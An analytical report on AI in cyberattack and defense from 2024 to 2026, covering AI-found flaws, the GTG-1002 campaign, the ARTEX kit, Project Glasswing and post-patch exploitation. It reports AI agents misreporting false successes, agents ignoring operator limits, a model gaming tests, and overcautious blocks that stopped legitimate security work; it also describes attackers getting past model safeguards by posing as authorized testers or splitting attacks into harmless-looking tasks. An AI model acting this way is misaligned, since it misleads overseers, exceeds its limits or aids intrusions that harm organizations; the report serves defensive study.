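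Existing email filters still seem to work against phishing. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, the part of Google that companies call in after a break-in. Email phishing started only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and Kutscher credits better automated controls. Phishing by telephone rose to 11%, since calls don't pass through mail filters. He does not attribute that rise to AI. Attackers were the first to use language models for phishing, but defenses against phishing emails were already in place.

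### Finding flaws

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws in code, had found its first flaw in real software. The flaw was in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside many phones, browsers and other products. SQLite's developers fixed it before they released the affected version, so no ordinary user was exposed.

Google announced a second SQLite case in July 2025. It had signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw that nobody else knew about, and Big Sleep helped locate the flaw in time. The attackers had found it first, whether or not they used AI, so being the first to use AI for a task does not guarantee that defenders will find a particular flaw before attackers do.

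Defenders then scaled up quickly. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* summarizes examples from a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Big Sleep found 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source software in August 2025. By February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had reported more than 500 serious flaws it found with its model Claude Opus 4.6. In the same period, AISLE found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, including one from 1998. Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of flaws.

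These are the finders' own counts, but outsiders can check many of them because a project's developers must accept a flaw as real before they fix it. The briefing lists Big Sleep's discoveries as evidence of growing offensive capability, although Google used them for defense by reporting them to the developers.

Attackers were trying to do the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 11, 2026) describes one group that told Gemini to act as a security expert examining a router. Others experimented with an add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 old cases from a Chinese platform for reporting flaws. A North Korean group sent AI thousands of repetitive requests to analyze published flaws and check exploits for them.

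The same report announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the check that many services require after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but an attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered the attack.

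Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Most of its evidence is in the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These clues make it very likely that a model wrote the script, but they are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google's other argument is based on the kind of flaw. The program's developer had written in a mistaken exception to the second check, and older scanning tools, which look for crashes and similar errors, tend to miss faulty logic of this kind. Language models are good at spotting it, but so are careful human readers.

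If Google is right, attackers found their first known AI-assisted zero-day 18 months after Big Sleep's first success. By September 2025, an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to find weaknesses in its victims' systems, and counting that instead shortens the gap to about ten months. The 18-month gap is the better comparison with Big Sleep, because finding a badly configured server at one company is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw in software that thousands of companies use.

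### Writing exploits

The best early example of AI in cyberdefense is XBOW, an autonomous system for finding flaws in software. In June 2025 it reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The companies usually ask for a demonstration that a flaw can do harm, so the ranking is indirect evidence that XBOW could write working exploits. It is not evidence that XBOW was better than the best human researchers, because many modest findings can also earn a high rank.

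Attackers had a comparable case about three months later, when GTG-1002 had Claude write and test exploits against live targets. I would not put much weight on that gap, because XBOW must have been working for some time before it topped the leaderboard, and GTG-1002 had to build its system before anyone noticed it. iTnews reports that during 2025 another China-linked group got advice on exploitation from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. By November 2026, Google had found a criminal system, exploit_agent, that turned newly published patches into attacks without human help.

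### Running intrusions

After getting past the first flaw, an attacker still has to learn how the network is arranged, collect passwords, reach other machines, find something worth stealing and copy it out. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. A person was still closely directing that operation.

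One month later Anthropic detected GTG-1002, which it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

A human operator chose each target. The group's software then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies doing authorized tests. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, mostly with standard open-source tools. It then waited for an operator to approve the break-in. The operators also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In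 one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt whether the campaign was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic reported. By Anthropic's own account, Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company calculated the percentage. It also names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own records.

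The figure of 80 to 90% for Claude's share of the work seems unreliable. Share of the work is also a poor measure of autonomy, because ten minutes of choosing targets and approving break-ins can matter more than four hours of scanning. But Anthropic had direct records of what the operators asked Claude to do, which are much better evidence than the style of a script, so it seems safe to accept that Claude carried out large parts of several real intrusions.

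Cases from 2026 show a similar mix of human and machine work. In the second quarter, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud computers. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the attacker then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and carry out a large theft of passwords and access keys in less than six hours. The stolen credentials included thousands that belonged to other parties. The agents ran the scans and fixed problems as they arose. Even so, Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In another case, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AI agent had searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual work.

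### ARTEX and other ready-made kits

GTG-1002 built its own system, but by the second half of 2026 an attacker could download one. In July, a developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing kit that turns an instruction in ordinary language into tasks for several AI agents. It relies on outside models, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

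On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were capable, cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when the user described an attack as a test.

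About a month passed between the release of ARTEX as a tool for defenders and its known use in attacks. The developer, who says it was only for authorized testing, removed it on October 8. By then other people had copies, and modified versions and a paid edition are still in circulation. Attackers have also adopted other kits first used by testers, such as CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

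The extent of the damage ARTEX has done is unclear because accounts of the same events differ. One campaign went through a ConnectWise cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says it gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describe these as attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 actual compromises, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. iAfrica also reports more than 200 targets and at least nine compromises for an espionage group called Vapor Panda, whereas The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140. The lower figures are safer to use until someone explains the differences.

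Researchers also counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, including panels run by honest testers as well as criminals. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents by luring them to decoy computers, but could not confirm the agents' reports of what they had done elsewhere. Claude often reported false successes to GTG-1002, so caution about such reports is sensible. One campaign Amazon saw was stealing keys to commercial AI models and using them to pay for the search for more keys. Criminals can therefore use an AI company's models through a customer's stolen account even if the company bans them.

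The strongest evidence of harm comes from South Korea. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions there. iAfrica reports that, in a separate case, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly carried out with ARTEX.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders first used AI to run intrusions. GTG-1002 is the earliest well-documented case, but companies rarely publish the results of tests on their own networks because doing so would help attackers. Penetration testers may well have run AI-led intrusions before September 2025 without disclosing them publicly.

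### Detecting intrusions

Defenders have their longest lead in detection. Entrants in the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, trained programs to tell attacks from normal network connections. Security companies were selling detectors that used machine learning well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Attackers have since begun using AI to get past detectors. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported malware that could change its behavior while running. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* gives two examples that his team at Google found. In live operations, APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL that queried a language model as it ran. The other program, PROMPTFLUX, tried to use Gemini to rewrite itself but was still experimental. Many detectors work by recognizing known code,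 so a program that keeps changing is harder to catch.

Other attackers had a model write harmless code to hide the harmful part. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a program called LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organizations. It contained 32 pieces of code that checked whether the computer was set to daylight saving time.

In 2025, organizations noticed the first signs of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43% the year before. But the median time intruders remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Kutscher thinks attackers probably got better at avoiding detection, and he doesn't tie either change to AI.

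For now, AI agents may be easier to detect than skilled human attackers. Google says that kits such as ARTEX "trade stealth for velocity", since they send a lot of traffic and leave recognizable traces. But early detection only helps if the security team responds in time. A team that takes half a day to investigate an alert will be too late if the attacker needs three hours.

### First uses and ordinary break-ins

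These first uses don't show how often AI causes break-ins. In March 2026, Mandiant said it did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Kutscher blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures. Exploits were the most common way in, as they had been for six years, and accounted for 32%.

That judgment is compatible with GTG-1002, because a handful of AI-run intrusions would hardly show in a worldwide total. The judgment may also understate the role of AI, since investigators see what an attacker did inside a network but usually learn little about the preparation. The victim's records probably won't show whether a chatbot improved a phishing message or corrected a script.

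Eight months later Google and Mandiant were more worried, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, but they said attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. India's computer emergency agency had reached the same conclusion in October, and added that AI found such weaknesses faster and on a larger scale than human attackers. AI has so far mostly raised the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. The uncovered share was already large for reasons that have little to do with AI.

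### Why the dates are uncertain

Defenders have every reason to announce a first success, and attackers have every reason to hide one. This *reporting bias* makes defenders look earlier than they were. Suppose that attackers used AI for a task for *a* months before the earliest case that anyone knows about, and that the delay for defenders was *d* months. Then

**true lead of defenders = recorded lead − (a − d)**

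Defenders' recorded lead in finding unknown flaws in popular software is 18 months. If Google announced Big Sleep's first discovery after one month, and criminals had been hiding similar discoveries for a year, the true lead would be 18 − (12 − 1) = 7 months. Both delays are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *a*. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told reporters in May that for every zero-day Google could trace to AI there were "probably many more", SiliconANGLE reports.

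Several known cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Google found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left open to the internet, and another open server held more than 23,800 stolen keys and passwords. An Iranian group revealed the addresses of its own control servers while asking Gemini for help with a script. More careful attackers would leave fewer traces, and attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in any AI company's records. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

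These reports are also biased in the other direction, because most come from companies that sell AI models or security products and benefit from the publicity a frightening discovery brings. Google's public announcement of its November findings also advertised its AI Threat Defense product, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) shows. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues that Claude's abilities are also crucial for defense.

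Companies also like to announce firsts. Anthropic claimed the first documented cyberattack that AI largely carried out at scale. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* calls JADEPUFFER, which broke into a victim's database and then extorted the victim, the "first documented agentic threat actor". In November 2026, Google announced the first exploitation it had seen without a human in the loop. All three claims could be true, because each company counts something slightly different. Reports are more convincing when they come from people with other interests, such as the South Korean police or the SQLite developers who had to fix what Big Sleep found.

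Some of the orders in the table would hold even if a lot of activity was hidden. Attackers cannot plausibly have concealed enough to overturn the defenders' lead in detection. Secret use by attackers would only lengthen their lead in writing deceptive messages with language models. Defenders were probably the first to find unknown flaws in popular software, since attackers could only have beaten them by doing it before November 2024, with much weaker models. In writing exploits, the defenders' recorded lead is so short that one criminal who started in the spring of 2025 and was never caught would reverse it.

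## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the model first

Attackers and defenders took up AI in no planned order between 2024 and 2026, but in April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders one model first, through Project Glasswing. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable.

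Withholding the model lengthens the attackers' access lag in the formula for W, and early access lets defenders start sooner. Commey models this kind of head start. Anthropic publishes running totals for part of the work, so outsiders can see roughly how far the defenders' repairs have come.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

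By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

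Outside testers also saw a large jump. Anthropic's May 22 follow-up, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for testing long attacks. It also had the best results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploit writing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one shows that a model can take over an unmonitored network.

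On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in water, power, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

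That same month, the public got Claude Fable 5, a restricted model of the same class that blocked cyber work useful for attack as well as defense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic set the blocks cautiously, so they also stopped some legitimate security work. On June 12, after the US government issued an export control directive, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Red Hot Cyber reports that the suspension applied to all Glasswing partners, which shows that defenders can suddenly lose their head start when they depend on a model hosted by someone else.

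By August Anthropic was widening access again, this time mainly to the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot instruct the model directly, which makes it much harder to ask for an exploit. In October the company moved Glasswing members into a three-tier access program for vetted security professionals.

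OpenAI has imposed similar restrictions. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting researchers and organizations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

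### From candidate to installed patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for the open-source part of the work. Each entry starts as a *candidate*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report.

By November 2 the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the code's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 candidates that Claude rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved either rating.

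The report goes privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some ask for candidate flaws without waiting for the outside review. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. If they release a patch sooner, the details come out about 45 days later, to give users time to install it. A high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix. Many users may not have installed that fix, and the dashboard's totals don't measure how many have.

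The table compares the totals on two dates. Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves several of the May figures.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
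| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week and received reports of about 150. The backlog tripled, even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

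The true backlog is probably smaller, because some unreviewed reports are false alarms and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers released without an announcement. Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November total, so if the May total still contained duplicates, the improvement from 6% to 12% is slightly overstated. The main problem is still that Claude finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic acknowledged this within weeks of the launch, and some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly.

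Mozilla did much better with its own software. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Those fixes in one release are equal in number to 43% of all the patches on Anthropic's dashboard, which come from hundreds of projects over many months. Mozilla has staff who know Firefox's code and can release a new version when they are ready, while a volunteer who receives an unexpected report has to fit the work around other commitments.

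Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI models can also write many of the patches, but someone has to check that each one works and breaks nothing else.

In October, Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by skipping outside review for projects that agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes the new service, OSS Scanner, which sends Claude's findings straight to maintainers, who get them sooner but have to check them themselves. The findings carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. The company recommends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

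### VulnCheck's criticism

On November 9 Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, argued that the project had fallen short of the expectations set at its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Garrity also traced 442 CVEs, entries in the public catalog of known flaws, to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. He knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

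The 217 fixes and the 629 on the dashboard measure different things. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard total covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 are those that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Anthropic hides the name of the affected program in the ledger until the disclosure period ends, so it may also be slow to update a finding's status. Garrity's comparison of nearly 12,000 new findings with only 15 more fixes since September relies on that status, so it is weak evidence that patching had stalled.

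Both totals leave out the fixes that Glasswing's partners make privately in their own products. According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. The private fixes could be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders cannot check how many the partners have completed.

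Attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity sees as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one of the two, in the publishing platform Ghost, let people without an account read the database, so at least some of the flaws were valuable to attackers. We would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders fixed most of them before attackers learned about them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that people found without AI.

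The complaint from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, is stronger. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, nine were still waiting for an assessment. The project had rejected 19 of the remaining 25, about three-quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

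Anthropic's 94.2% applies only to candidates that the outside firms reviewed, so it may not contradict that rejection rate. A bug can also be real without being a security flaw, for example if an attacker can't reach the faulty code. Cornelißen recounts an earlier case in which Stenberg's team spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws and ended up with one low-severity flaw.

Other projects have had better results, and so has curl at least once. Stenberg credits the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption program, found only two false reports among 74, though just five of the 74 had earned a CVE. An OpenSSL representative told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and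 sometimes better. Professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of the scanner and judged one invalid and 11 duplicates.

VulnCheck sells its own information about software flaws, so it has a commercial reason to play down a competing source. Cornelißen also has an interest, because he runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but carefully checking findings for 15 projects is a different task from scanning more than a thousand.

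### How long the head start lasts

Attackers could end the head start by stealing a restricted model or getting around its safeguards, but nobody can predict when. Researchers can more easily estimate when a comparable open-weight model will arrive, because they have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The UK institute's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap combines two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives less weight to the longer gap because it has only a few cyber ranges to test on.

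Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has measured both a general lag and a cyber lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. For cyber capability, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Counting each lag from the launch of Glasswing gives these rough end dates:

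| Measure | Lag | Head start would end in |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability (May 2026) | 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber (July 2026) | 4 to 7 months | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Early October to early November 2026 |

The cyber measures are the better guide, and they suggest the head start would last until autumn. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and the UK institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump on the usual schedule. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before April 7, so their head start was longer.

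The open-weight models of the summer were still well behind the top US models. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described joint British and American tests of Moonshot's new model. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

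Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company held back the weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It had released them by the end of October.

The security company Irregular then tested the released model on 13 simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks, so defenders' head start over open-weight models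 probably lasted past the earlier dates in the table.

For simpler attacks, though, an attacker may not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In a November test on websites with planted flaws, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any Google, xAI or OpenAI model tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* puts its cost at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, though that leaves out part of a full scan. The test did not include Mythos Preview, and finding planted website flaws is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw in a well-tested operating system.

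A second comparison, run by the company Vals on simulated company networks, does include a restricted model. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for a cyber model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, on the-geek.ru, reports these results secondhand, so the figures need caution. If they are right, restricting the strongest model delays attackers much less on ordinary network intrusions than on the hardest tasks.

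Anthropic expected the head start to last longer. On June 2 it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Estimates from open-weight models suggest that a head start of about seven months would have been a good result. After almost seven months, 88% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

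### Organizations outside the program

Staged access disadvantages everyone who has to wait. About 200 organizations had Mythos Preview by June, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios, which called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. A regional hospital is poorly placed to lobby and has fewer people to repair its systems if an attacker gets a similar model first.

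Anthropic's choice of members partly answers this objection. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, they can protect hundreds of millions of people who never had access to the model. Giving early access to the makers of widely used software therefore protects more targets than giving it to the same number of hospitals. Immediate general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as hospitals, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of the many flaws a hospital has to find and fix.

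Even after a partner fixes a shared flaw, outsiders stay exposed until they install the patch. Shared fixes also do not cover flaws in an outsider's custom software, or mistakes in settings that leave an important system open to the internet. Scans that return findings without giving access to the model could help many more of these organizations, but in August Anthropic offered such scans with Mythos 5 only to paying business customers.

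## The race after a patch: PaperCut and PHP in 2026

Most of the flaws that Glasswing's members find will lead to a public patch, from which attackers can also learn that a flaw exists, roughly where it is and which versions of the program still have it. Before the patch, they would have to search the whole program without knowing whether there was anything to find.

AI speeds up the attacker's side of this race more than the defender's. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Google's analysts think language models are especially effective against patched flaws, because everything an attacker needs to study is in a limited set of public material. An attacker can also let a model fail many times on a private test machine with little downside. Once one attempt works, the same exploit may work against thousands of targets.

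Defenders must find every copy of the program, check that the new version doesn't break anything and agree on a time to interrupt the service. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that many institutions still schedule this work around meetings and maintenance periods. AI can help find the copies and test the new version, but it can't make a hospital willing to shut down its records system during working hours.

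Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 20 days after a patch's release to produce an exploit and that most targets have installed the patch after 40 days. The window is 20 days long. If AI cuts the attackers' work to half a day, the window grows to 39.5 days, even though defenders are no slower. The added days come at the start of the window, when the fewest targets have the patch. Even faster attackers could add at most another half day, so the window's length then depends almost entirely on how long defenders take to install the patch.

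### PaperCut, August 2026

PaperCut is an Australian company whose software manages and charges for printing, often in schools and universities. On August 27, 2026, it warned that attackers were breaking into its customers' servers and urged customers to immediately restrict web access to trusted addresses. It released emergency patches the next day and a stronger set a few hours later, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026). The attackers combined two zero-days that together let someone without a password run code on the server. The security company Huntress found only limited signs of these attacks among its own customers.

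Defenders used AI quickly too. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure.

The mass attack came after the patch. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers through a network of decoy systems, had been watching one attacker's server since early July. On August 31, four days after PaperCut's warning, this probably Russian-speaking attacker started work on the two flaws:

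| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 14:44 | Attacker sets up a workspace | 0 |
| August 31, 16:09 | First tool lists 462 possible targets | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| August 31, 18:39 | First intrusion, in Australia | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| August 31, 21:00 | Administrator control of that victim's network | about 6 hours |
| September 1, 08:30 | Full campaign begins | about 18 hours |
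| September 1, 23:12 | More than 223 installations compromised | about 32 hours |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last recorded intrusion | 49 hours |

The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents running a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When the full campaign began, the agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end, the attacker had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Schools, universities and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the installations.

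We can't assume that AI could turn any patch into an attack in four hours, because this attacker began with PaperCut's advisory and both versions of the software, and also searched for exploits that other people had published. We also don't know how long a skilled person would have taken without AI. The first hour of the full campaign is stronger evidence of what automation adds, since a human team would struggle to break into 78 separate networks in that time.

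The attacker became a *domain administrator*, with control over the accounts and computers on the victim's whole network, at only 12 organizations. This took between five minutes and almost two and a half hours. The other 97% of organizations did not necessarily resist the attack successfully. GreyNoise found that the attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in, and had already collected passwords or other credentials from 280 installations. The attacker, or someone who buys the credentials, could use some of them later.

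The agents also disobeyed their operator, who had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China. GreyNoise's count by country includes 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries, one of them in China.

### PHP, October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. In October 2026 its developers patched PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in decades-old code that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that proving the flaws exploitable took a chain of steps close to the limit of what people could manage, and that frontier models had made such work much easier.

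Defenders seem to have had the first chance here. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI said a researcher had used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical PHP flaw and that Wiz had independently found both flaws. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others then spent about two months privately preparing fixes and protections.

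Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, before a patch was available, according to the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Details leaked publicly a few days later, and the maintainers released the patch on October 21, a day earlier than planned. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* reports that several European government, health and education websites shut down temporarily as a precaution. The closures disrupted these services even if nobody had broken into the sites.

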